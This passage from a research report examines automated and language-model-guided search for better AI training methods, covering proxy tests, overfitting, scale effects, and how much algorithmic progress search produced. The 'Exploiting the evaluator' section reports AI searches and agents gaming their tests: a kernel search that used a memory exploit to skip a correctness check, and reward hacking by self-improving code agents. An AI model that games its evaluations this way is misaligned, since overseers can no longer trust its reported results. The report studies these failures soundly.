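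The team then used the same data split for every program, hid the answers and computed the scores outside the agents' control. The average rank was now 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. Choosing the final program with the data that had guided the search worked nearly as well as choosing it with data the search had not used, so the agents had not overfitted much. But the new procedure also stopped agents from inflating their own scores, so the improvement may not be due to less noise alone.

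### Overfitting to the search tasks

A search overfits when it selects candidates that suit the peculiarities of its own tasks, as happened when Chalmers evolved learning rules on a single task. The standard defence is a held-out evaluator, which scores the result on data or tasks that the search never used.

Recent evidence suggests that language-model agents overfit less than one might fear. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents improved models on eight datasets, with up to several hundred attempts on each. The agents saw only their validation scores, which closely tracked results on a second, hidden set.

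The proposed explanation is that good strategies are short. In a test of this, a language model compressed each strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens, too short to hold much about the peculiarities of a validation set. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from the note and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, it came within 5% of the original result or beat it.

The mathematics works as follows. If the validation data can affect the result only by selecting one of K possible descriptions, then with probability 1 − δ the validation accuracy differs from the true accuracy by at most

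√( ln(2K/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of validation examples. Bertran and colleagues also ran a version in which agents learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. After 50 attempts and seven improvements, about 14 million histories of such answers are possible. With 5,000 examples, this raises the bound only from 2.4 percentage points to 4.7, because K appears inside a logarithm. The agents did as well with these yes-or-no answers as with exact scores.

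Overfitting returned when the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the hidden one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Some agents had trained on the validation examples.

This supports held-out testing, but the guarantee covers only new examples of the same task, not a different task or a larger model. A bound of several points also cannot confirm the gains of under one point that researchers often seek in large models. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) sets a harder test for agents that choose training data for language models. The agents see detailed results on one set of benchmarks, but a hidden set determines their final score. For programming, the hidden set is a different benchmark.

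### Rankings that change with scale

A proxy can measure small-scale performance perfectly and still rank candidates wrongly for full scale. Longer training alone can change the order. Li and Talwalkar trained four language-model designs for 3,600 passes over the data. A design found by random search was second after 300 passes, 0.1 behind the leader in perplexity, but finished last.

Weight sharing, the shortcut behind ENAS and DARTS, uses a more distant proxy because it scores designs without training each one separately. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested it in a space of 64 designs, small enough to train every design fully ten times. The shared-weight ranking had a tau of 0.46 to 0.51 with the true ranking. The design it ranked first was, on average, about the 16th to 19th best, whereas a random choice would average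 32nd or 33rd. The scores were useful for ruling out bad designs but hardly separated the good ones. For DARTS, *SGAS* (2019) reports a tau of 0.16 for one version and −0.29 for the other.

Gains on small test tasks often fail to carry over partly because the scores are noisy. *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) scored 10,000 designs, trained their shared weights for another tenth of a pass through the data, and scored the designs again. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.547, where 1 would mean the same order.

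But weight sharing also produces systematic errors. *To Share or Not To Share* (Pourchot, Ducarouge and Sigaud, 2020) compared its rankings with those from a catalogue of 423,000 fully trained networks. Recomputing the batch-normalization statistics for each design raised the rank correlation from 0.08–0.34 to 0.46–0.71, depending on the search space. Even so, weight sharing did not consistently beat random search with the same compute. In one space the correlation was 0.64, yet the method's top choice was worse than random search's because the shared weights overrated designs with a particular operation near the input. Errors at the top of the ranking do the most damage because that is where a search picks its designs.

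A search for data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, shows the effect of scale more directly. Google's AutoAugment used reinforcement learning to choose which alterations to apply, how often and how strongly, and scored its choices on small models and reduced datasets. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) then measured the best strength on CIFAR-10 for seven network widths and eight training-set sizes. The best strength rose steadily with both width and training-set size, whereas AutoAugment had used the same strength for every width and size. The effect of training-set size was surprising because people usually expect small datasets to need more augmentation.

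RandAugment picks among 14 alterations at random and leaves just two numbers to tune, the number of alterations per image and their strength. With so few settings, researchers can tune it directly on the full task. These are the ImageNet accuracies for three networks, from smallest to largest:

| Network | Standard augmentation | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
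| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.2% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0% | 84.4% | 85.0% |

AutoAugment's choices helped every network, but on the larger two they gave less than half of RandAugment's gain. The comparison suggests searching for the general form of a method on small tasks and setting any scale-dependent numbers at full size. Celo2 takes much the same approach by leaving the learning rate to its user.

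### Testing at several scales

Researchers can catch some of these failures by testing algorithms on tasks of several sizes. The search that found Lion did this, but Lion's advantage still mostly disappeared on language models, so the larger tests also have to resemble the algorithm's final use.

Researchers can extrapolate by fitting a curve to results at several sizes and extending it to larger ones. Suppose a method saves 12% of training compute at one size, 10% at ten times the compute and 8% at a hundred times. A straight line predicts a saving of 4% at ten thousand times. But if each measurement has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the prediction has a standard error of 4.4 points, so the method might easily save nothing. Both figures assume that the trend is a straight line. A smooth curve also cannot predict a sudden failure, such as VeLO's on a large language model.

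Extrapolation can work over shorter ranges. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a curve to results from one and two parallel agents and predicted results for eight, with a typical error of 3.6 percentile points. They took one of the curve's three constants from an earlier language model. However, they were predicting search performance across a fourfold increase in agents, which is little evidence of how training methods perform across a thousandfold increase in compute.

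Some small tests do predict larger ones well. In *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019), rankings after short and longer training had a correlation of 0.90 for 20 random designs. It was 0.73 for 20 designs from a trained controller, perhaps because those designs were all fairly good and so harder to tell apart. A small test can therefore become less useful as a search finds better designs.

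### Exploiting the evaluator

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a search that uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor. The company reported a median speedup of 1.52 times on 186 of 250 tasks, and at least 50 times on some operations. Faster kernels can speed up AI training, so a search like this could contribute to a self-improvement loop.

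Some of the speedups were false. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user found the search had discovered a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company confirmed this. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the test collection, describes a similar trick, in which a kernel that does nothing passes because the evaluator reads its output from memory that already holds the right answer.

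*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes Sakana AI's response. A new version of the search achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 times after the researchers removed tasks with exploitable flaws. They built a stricter evaluator that varies the inputs and starting values and measures running time in several ways. On this evaluator's tasks, the search still found real improvements, making some operations up to 2.5 times faster.

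Large searches are especially vulnerable to flaws in the test because they keep the highest score among many candidates. Suppose one candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw and outscores all the programs that don't. A search of ten candidates then picks a program that exploits the flaw about 1% of the time, a search of a thousand about 63%, and a search of five thousand more than 99%.

Experiments with agents show a similar trend. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), compared scores on tests that agents could see with scores on hidden ones. The visible score rose without a gain on the hidden tests in 73.8% of kernel optimizations and 46.8% of optimizations on a set of algorithm problems. The share of these cases grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Lucky and overfitted programs would also count, so the figures probably overstate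 deliberate exploitation. Having agents criticize their own work reduced the kernel figure by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it did not help consistently on the algorithm problems and sometimes made matters worse. Reward hacking declined across successive agents in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), so the trend is not inevitable.

### How proxy quality limits the loop

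All these errors weaken the correlation between a candidate's proxy score and its true gain at full scale. If both follow bell curves, the winner's expected true gain is

ρ × σ_t × E_N

where ρ is that correlation and E_N is the expected top score among N candidates, in standard deviations (3.24 for a thousand). In the noise example, ρ is 0.45. Doubling it to 0.9 would double the winner's true gain, from 1.4 points to 2.9. To get the same result by testing more candidates, the search would need about ten billion instead of a thousand.

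Full-scale tests can make up for a poor proxy. If researchers take the ten of the thousand candidates that score best on the proxy and measure each one perfectly at full scale, the winner's expected gain rises from 1.4 points to about 2.6. But a laboratory that wants to improve frontier training can run very few full-scale tests. Such tests are hard to avoid for scale-dependent innovations, whose benefit changes with training compute.

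These final tests also take time. If a confirming run takes two months and each improvement has to build on the last, at most six improvements can be made in a year, however quickly AI systems propose new ideas. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) describes the same bottleneck in drug development, where the final test exists but is too slow and expensive for rapid trial and improvement.

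Laboratories can loosen this limit somewhat. They can test several changes in one large run, though this makes it harder to tell which change helped, and they can use training runs they already planned as tests. Some improvements can also be tested without a frontier training run. For example, researchers can time a kernel on the processor where it will run, as long as they can trust the evaluator. AI systems might also design better proxies, which would make every later search more effective. That would be more promising than generating more candidates, but researchers would still need some full-scale results to learn whether the new proxies were better.

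## How much measured progress in deep learning came from automated search

Developers can now train a language model to a given level of performance with far less compute than they needed in 2012. Automated search seems to have contributed to only one of the methods behind this reduction, a small component called SwiGLU, and developers could probably have achieved the same gain without the search. This suggests that automated search has not been an important source of AI progress.

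### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. A method that reaches a given loss with half the compute has a gain of 2. Since nobody can retrain ten years of old models at full size, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the total gain from published results. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula for the loss:

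L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff is the number of parameters and D_eff is the amount of training text, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication. In this model, better algorithms have the same effect as more parameters and more training text.

The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending such a trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000 times, a figure that later papers quote for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, because no pair of models in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000 times. They also estimate that the compute used for training grew about a million-fold over the same years, so algorithms were the smaller part of the improvement.

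The formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this assumption can bias estimates of progress. If developers with better algorithms train on less data, because they can beat their rivals without more, a fit to their results will underestimate the value of data and overestimate the yearly progress in algorithms. If they train on more data than their rivals, the error goes the other way. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could be estimated as 93% or 16.5%.

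Whitfill also compared the fitted value of β, about 0.04, with the 0.37 found in controlled experiments. Taken at face value, the gap means the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. Because the rate compounds, dividing it by nine would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. Whitfill warns that the gap could have many other causes, and a threefold gain seems far too low given the experiments described below. Still, one of the 2024 paper's authors calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The same author guesses that software progress, including better data and training after pretraining, is now about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50.

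### Two changes that account for most of the gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the gain experimentally. They trained a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped individual components for older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
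| Normalizing values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU, an older activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

The gains overlap. Based on the results for each change separately, reversing four changes at once should have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but it raised it by a factor of only 1.33. Even including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the measured gain at this scale was a factor of 7.9, which leaves most of the factor of 22,000 unexplained.

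Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The loss above the minimum that any model could reach fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for Transformers, where C is training compute. The Transformer is a scale-dependent innovation because these exponents differ. They imply that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage in compute efficiency by about 2.4. The extrapolated gain from switching from an LSTM to an early Transformer is 352-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a notable model in 2023.

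The other large change corrected how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Under the Kaplan rule of 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, both would increase by about 3.2 times. The estimated gain from switching rules is 3.7 times at 2023 scale, assuming developers had been following the older rule.

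All the remaining changes together contribute another factor of 2.6, which brings the total gain to about 3,360 times. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied gains into sums.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so a developer who adopted the Transformer in 2017 and never changed it would still have moved further ahead of the LSTM each year by using more compute. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues' sequence of growing Transformers improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers, which comes from a design that uses only part of the network for each word. If compute stopped growing, much of the yearly gain would stop too, which would weaken a feedback loop that relies on software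 alone.

These figures rest on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has more than 20,000 times as many. Epoch AI objects that an earlier version of the study extended its results by about five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also put much more effort into scaling Transformers than LSTMs, so the LSTM's exponent may understate how well LSTMs can scale. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction changes the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The 88% share is therefore doubtful, but the two changes account for most of the gain throughout that range.

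Neither the Transformer nor the Chinchilla rule came from automated search. People designed the Transformer, and they found the Chinchilla rule by training models of many sizes and fitting curves to the results. A search on small proxy tasks might have missed the Transformer's value even if the Transformer had been in the search space. If the curves fitted to LSTMs and Transformers hold for very small models, the two are equally good at about 10^13 FLOP, and the LSTM is better with less compute.

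### The origins of 36 innovations

The experiments cover only a few innovations. Barnett's catalogue is longer, with 36 pretraining innovations from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, but it doesn't record how they were found, so this report adds that classification in the last column of the table. An entry counts if an automated search proposed the method or one of its components.

| Category | Entries | Examples | With an ancestor found by search |
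|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | Transformer, SwiGLU, rotary position encoding | 1 |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | Byte-pair encoding, removal of duplicate lines | 0 |
| Efficiencies | 7 | FlashAttention, 8-bit number formats | 0 |
| Scaling laws | 2 | Chinchilla, Llama 3's own version | 0 |
| Scaling up training | 9 | Ways to split a model across many processors | 0 |
| Training | 6 | AdamW, predicting several words at once | 0 |

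SwiGLU appears to be the only entry that qualifies, but a few others come close. Byte-pair encoding builds a model's vocabulary automatically by merging common pairs of characters, but people wrote the merging procedure. GPipe, which splits a network's layers across processors, used AmoebaNet as a test case. A search produced that network, but not the splitting method. The hardest case to classify is a 2023 scheme for keeping processors busy when they would otherwise wait for one another. It includes a program that looks for a good schedule for a given model, but people came up with the main idea, which was to split the backward calculation into two parts that can run at different times.

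One of the 36 entries in Barnett's catalogue is 2.8%, but the entries differ hugely in importance, and a catalogue of other models would differ slightly. For example, one that included NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 would add Primer's squared response function. Barnett's catalogue does not include Lion.

### From Swish to SwiGLU

An activation function changes each value that passes between a network's layers. Without one, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. In 2017 the standard choice was ReLU, max(0, x), and people had already proposed many replacements. A 2024 survey, *Three Decades of Activations*, covers 400 activation functions.

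*Searching for Activation Functions* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017) adapted its search space from the search that produced the PowerSign update rule. Each candidate formula applied functions such as squares, sines and exponentials to the input x and combined the results, sometimes over several rounds. When the search space was small, the researchers tried every formula. For spaces with about a trillion formulas, they used reinforcement learning to train a controller that proposed candidates. They scored each candidate by the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 classifier that used it, after 10,000 training steps.

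The best formulas were short. The researchers tried eight of them in three larger networks, and six carried over successfully. They chose this one and named it Swish:

Swish(x) = x · σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β is either fixed or learned. Like ReLU, Swish is close to x for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones, but it is smooth and dips slightly below zero in between. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another.

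Two earlier papers had described Swish with β = 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) named it SiLU in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, which introduced GELU, a function that replaces σ with the cumulative normal distribution. They found that SiLU was worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) proposed the same function in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, about eight months before the Swish paper. They derived it from their earlier work on energy-based networks. In a hard version of Tetris, their small SiLU networks averaged 214 points, against 191 with ReLU. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledged that Swish with β = 1 was the same as Elfwing's function.

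Swish reached language models through Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. Part of each Transformer layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, applies an activation function f, and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer replaced f(xW) with

f(xW) ⊗ xV

where V is another matrix and ⊗ multiplies matching entries. Yann Dauphin and colleagues had introduced this gating in 2016, with σ as the function. Shazeer tried other functions and made the gated layers narrower to keep the compute equal. These are the losses after full training, where lower is better.

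| Function | Without gating | With gating |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 1.648 |
| σ | not tested | 1.663 |
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 (SwiGLU) |

Without gating, Swish was slightly worse than ReLU. Gating with no activation function gave about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU, and gating with GELU matched SwiGLU to within the variation between runs. Narang and colleagues later found much the same pattern. Shazeer did not explain why the gated layers worked, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". His work was a small search by hand over a few candidates that a knowledgeable person had picked.

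Many developers adopted SwiGLU, including those of the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). SwiGLU was convenient but not necessary, since Google's Gemma models use the GELU gate instead (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, 2026).

### Search's share of the gain

The search deserves some credit for finding a useful function from a general set of options, and the researchers tested that function more widely than anyone had before. Shazeer cited the Swish paper, so the search probably helped bring the function to his attention. But without the search, developers would still have had SiLU, as well as GELU, which works equally well in a gate.

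On a logarithmic scale, search's share of the total gain is

ln(gain due to search) / ln(total gain)

The low estimate of search's share is zero, because the GELU gate could have replaced SwiGLU with no loss. The high estimate credits search with all of SwiGLU's 1.17-fold gain, which on a log scale is 1.9% of the 3,360-fold total (ln 1.17 / ln 3,360), or 1.6% of the 22,000-fold total. The high estimate is generous, since most of SwiGLU's benefit comes from the gating, which people invented. For very small models, the share would be about 8% of the 7.9-fold gain, but only because the Transformer helps them less. For large models, the low estimate is probably closer to the truth.

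Speeding up this kind of search would therefore have made little difference to language models. Even if search had produced a second innovation as good as SwiGLU, developers would have saved only about another 15% of their training compute over the whole period.

### What the estimate leaves out

Automated tuning of training settings is the most obvious omission, because it is a form of search and nearly everyone uses it. It can matter as much as a new optimizer. A twofold speedup, the most that Wen and colleagues got by tuning AdamW's learning rate, would be 8.5% of the reconstructed total. But these gains don't accumulate in the same way, because each new model needs tuning again and a fair comparison tunes the old model too.

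The Chinchilla rule is harder to classify. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, describes the work behind it as a very expensive sweep over training settings. Counting that work as automated search would raise the high estimate to about 18%. This definition seems too loose, because the researchers chose which models to train and inferred the rule from the pattern in the results. A search would have kept the best model and continued from there.

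Search has done better with images. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Automated search produced the network that achieved this reduction, the smallest EfficientNet. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given ImageNet accuracy halves every nine months, about as fast as for language models. Search's share of that progress must be well above 2%, though nobody seems to have measured it.

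Faster kernels don't count in these measures, which compare the number of arithmetic steps. Thirteen of Barnett's 36 innovations do mathematically equivalent work in less time or with less memory, so they can save a lot of money while showing almost no compute-equivalent gain. The same is true of kernels improved by search, including those behind AlphaEvolve's reported savings at Google. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that such savings have a limit, because a processor cannot be more than 100% busy.

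Data may matter more than any of these. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each combination of seven model recipes and seven text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data produced a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Developers of newer collections automate part of the selection by training classifiers to predict which text will help a model, but people designed the filtering methods. Patel and Han think good data may matter less for larger models, because those have room to learn from poor text too.

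Their study and the others in this section cover pretraining. Much of the recent improvement came from the training that follows it, in which developers used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this shift was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning searches for better behaviour, but people wrote its algorithms, and no widely used one appears to have come from automated search.

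The leading companies may also have methods that outsiders don't know about. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability differs between developers by a factor of up to 61, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress. Private data and engineering could explain much of this gap, but it is large enough that it could also include important results from automated search. Barnett's catalogue would miss such results because it covers only models whose developers published the details.

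Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction stops in 2023, and the last entry in Barnett's catalogue dates from December 2024. Nearly all searches guided by capable language models came later. The share of 0 to 2% therefore describes searches that used almost no knowledge of machine learning and could only choose among options people had specified. The largest gain of the period came from an architecture that was not among those options.

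## Search guided by language models and the tests of what it finds

Searches that use a language model avoid both limits of the earlier searches, because the model can write any program instead of choosing from a menu, and its training text includes much of the published research on machine learning. These searches have already improved several training methods, though mostly by tuning settings and combining published ideas. In careful comparisons, simpler procedures have often done about as well.

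### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, set the pattern. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to problems where checking an answer is easy but finding a good one is hard. One of them, the cap set problem, asks for the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The researchers wrote code that builds a set one point at a time, always adding the allowed point with the highest priority. The search evolved only the function that assigns priorities, starting from one that gave every point the same value. It repeats these steps:

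1. Choose one of several separate populations, called islands, and draw two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. Put both programs in a prompt, the worse one first, labelled as versions 0 and 1, and add the opening line of version 2.
3. Have the language model write the rest of version 2.
4. Run the new program. Discard it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, and otherwise store it with its score.
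5. From time to time, empty the worse half of the islands and restart each from a copy of a top program on a surviving island.

The prompt looks like a file of successive improvements, so another improvement is a natural continuation. After about a million proposals from a small, fast model, the search had found a program that built a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any found before. The researchers then read the program and worked out a simpler construction by hand.

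*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) kept this loop and enlarged most of its parts. A user marks the blocks of code that may change, up to hundreds of lines, and supplies the evaluator. Each round draws a parent program and a few others for inspiration. The prompt contains their code and scores, the output of earlier runs and any background from the user. The language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. Software applies the edits, then scores and stores the new program. A quick test can screen out weak candidates before a more demanding one. FunSearch needed evaluations that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate, so a candidate can be a method for training a model.

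The system's best-known mathematical result came from such a candidate. The researchers wanted a faster way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve evolved a gradient-based program to search for a multiplication algorithm instead of writing one directly. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says that the program emerged over 15 mutations, which changed the optimizer, loss function, starting values and settings. The program found a method with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 approach needs. AlphaEvolve had improved a training method, although only for one narrow problem. Google has also used AlphaEvolve's results in data centres and in training Gemini.

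### What changes when a language model proposes the edits

The language model replaces only one step of evolutionary search, the mutation. The database, the selection rule and the evaluator can stay the same.

AutoML-Zero edited its programs at random, whereas a language model can make several changes at once that are meant to work together. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the model enlarges an image classifier and, in the same reply, switches the optimizer from Adam to AdamW. Coordinated edits let a search reach a better program even when no partial solution along the way scores well, a situation that usually stops random search.

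The model also uses information that random mutation ignores. In a search by random mutation, scores affect only which programs are kept and copied. A language model receives the scores, and often error messages and logs, so its next proposal can address the reason a candidate failed.

The search space becomes every program that fits in the marked blocks, but the model doesn't sample it evenly. Its proposals cluster around code and ideas that were common in its training text. This helps explain why the searches need so few trials, and probably also why so many of their results look familiar.

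The language model that proposes candidates can now improve too, so a search that led to better language models could use one in its next run. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, but AlphaEvolve did better as its underlying model improved. Within a run, however, the weights usually stay fixed, and the model learns only from what is in each prompt.

### Searches for better training methods

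DiscoPOP, a 2024 project, used GPT-4 to write loss functions for preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the answers that people prefer. The researchers showed GPT-4 existing loss functions with their scores, tested its proposals on a model with about 7 billion parameters, and compared them with DPO, a standard method. The best proposal blends two known losses, the logistic loss that DPO uses and an exponential loss.

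*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) adds two steps to the usual loop. Before each proposal, the system retrieves notes drawn from published papers or samples of the data. After each experiment, a language model condenses the logs into a short report for later rounds. The researchers used the system to search for attention layers, ways to clean training text, and reinforcement learning algorithms.

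*Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis (Yang, 2026), includes a chapter on a closely related project, the search by Si and colleagues that nearly halved pretraining time on its benchmark. The group also used it to improve post-training, in which a small language model learned to solve mathematics problems. The reinforcement learning searches in both projects started from GRPO, a standard method in which a model answers each question several times and learns from the answers that beat the group's average.

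| Search | Candidates | Model in the final test | Baseline | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers, ASI-Evolve | 1,773 rounds | 1.3 billion parameters | DeltaNet, 51.04% | 52.01% |
| Reinforcement learning, ASI-Evolve | 300 rounds | 14 billion | GRPO, 45.92% | 50.96% |
| Reinforcement learning, Si and colleagues | 500 ideas | 1.5 billion | GRPO, 48.0% | 69.4% |
| Pretraining, Si and colleagues | 800 ideas | 124 million | nanoGPT, 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes |

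The first row shows average accuracy on a set of benchmarks, the second shows one hard mathematics test (OlympiadBench), and the third shows mathematics problems held back from training.

DeltaNet is a human-designed attention layer whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. ASI-Evolve screened designs in models of 20 million parameters and retested promising ones at 340 million, where 105 beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues then trained five of these at full size. The best scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet across 16 benchmarks, nearly three times the lead of Mamba2, a recent human design. But the search had used ten of those benchmarks to choose its designs, and on the other six the best design led DeltaNet by only 0.25 points. One of the five designs scored below Mamba2 overall.

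The reinforcement learning gains look larger. On one contest, AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 31.67%, but that contest has only 30 questions, so the difference is three or four correct answers. The rise of five points on OlympiadBench is better evidence. One successful algorithm compares each answer with every other answer in its group, instead of with the group's average. This sounds like a new principle, but with n answers, the average difference between one answer's reward R and the rewards of the others is

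n/(n − 1) × (R − group average)

The algorithm also passes each difference through a function that limits large values. If every answer is either right or wrong, this only rescales the differences, so the two calculations still differ only in scale. The algorithm's other changes, such as randomly ignoring some of the most influential words, probably matter more.

The search for ways to clean training text raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on 18 tests from 40.17% to 44.13%. Of that gain, 88% came from four multiple-choice tests on which the model trained on the original data had scored close to guessing. The new data helped the model past a threshold on those tests and made little difference on most of the others.

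In Si and colleagues' post-training search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the winning recipe early. It removed two safeguards from GRPO, one that corrects for how far the model has moved since it wrote its answers and one that limits that movement, and then tuned the settings. The recipe reached 69.4% accuracy, slightly above the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment. Each score was the highest validation accuracy reached during a run, so the winner's score is probably a little too high. Si and colleagues did not test whether their recipes work on larger models or other data.

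### AI4AI-Bench

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether agents can design training algorithms. An agent receives a research codebase, a starting model and a quick proxy test, and has four hours on one NVIDIA B300 processor to improve the training algorithm. Only the code carries over to a fresh machine, which runs it from the beginning for up to 12 hours. An evaluator that the agent never sees then scores the result. The original code is run and scored in the same way.

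The ten codebases cover ten families of algorithm. Two of them involve no training. One averages 72 existing models, and the other prunes most of a model's weights. The researchers tested six systems, each a language model with its harness, at up to six levels of reasoning effort. This gave 29 configurations and 290 attempts.

To combine ten different measures, Chi and colleagues gave the existing algorithm a score of 0.1 on every task. A better result scores

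0.1 + 0.9 × (result − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

where the optimum is the best value that the measure allows. A worse result scores between 0.1 and 0, the score of a model that knows nothing about the task. The pruning task uses the logarithm of perplexity.

The mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best with an average of 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191. In 124 attempts, the score was below 0.1. More than half of these scored at least 0.09, while 19 attempts produced no usable model. The last column averages the published scores for each task over all 29 configurations.

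| Task | Measure | Existing code | Best attempt | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban puzzles | Share solved | 0.170 | 1.00 | 0.338 |
| Pruning | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.325 |
| Preference optimization | Instructions followed | 0.424 | 0.622 | 0.187 |
| Image generation | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.171 |
| Unlearning | Balanced score | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.151 |
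| Averaging models | Image accuracy | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.121 |
| Reward modelling | Preference accuracy | 74.9 | 77.1 | 0.097 |
| Distillation | Contest mathematics | 0.436 | 0.449 | 0.086 |
| Molecule generation | Prediction error (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.089 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Programming problems | 0.127 | 0.138 | 0.091 |

Sokoban and pruning account for much of the overall result, and without them the mean falls to 0.124. On the last four tasks, the average attempt was slightly worse than leaving the code unchanged.

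### The optimum as a yardstick

A score of 1 is often impossible. On the pruning task it would require a perplexity of 1, which means predicting every word of the test text with certainty. The model had a perplexity of roughly 11 before pruning, so a method that pruned it without raising its perplexity would score only about 0.46. The best attempts scored 0.42, which is about 36% of the distance to a score of 1 but nearly 90% of the distance to the unpruned model's score.

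The low average therefore doesn't measure how far agents are from what a good algorithm could achieve. It also can't be used to compare them with people, because Chi and colleagues collected no human attempts. The existing code is a more useful reference point, and 166 of the 290 attempts at least matched it. But an agent that can beat only weak algorithms would contribute little to frontier training, where many people have already looked for improvements.

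### Changing how the model learns

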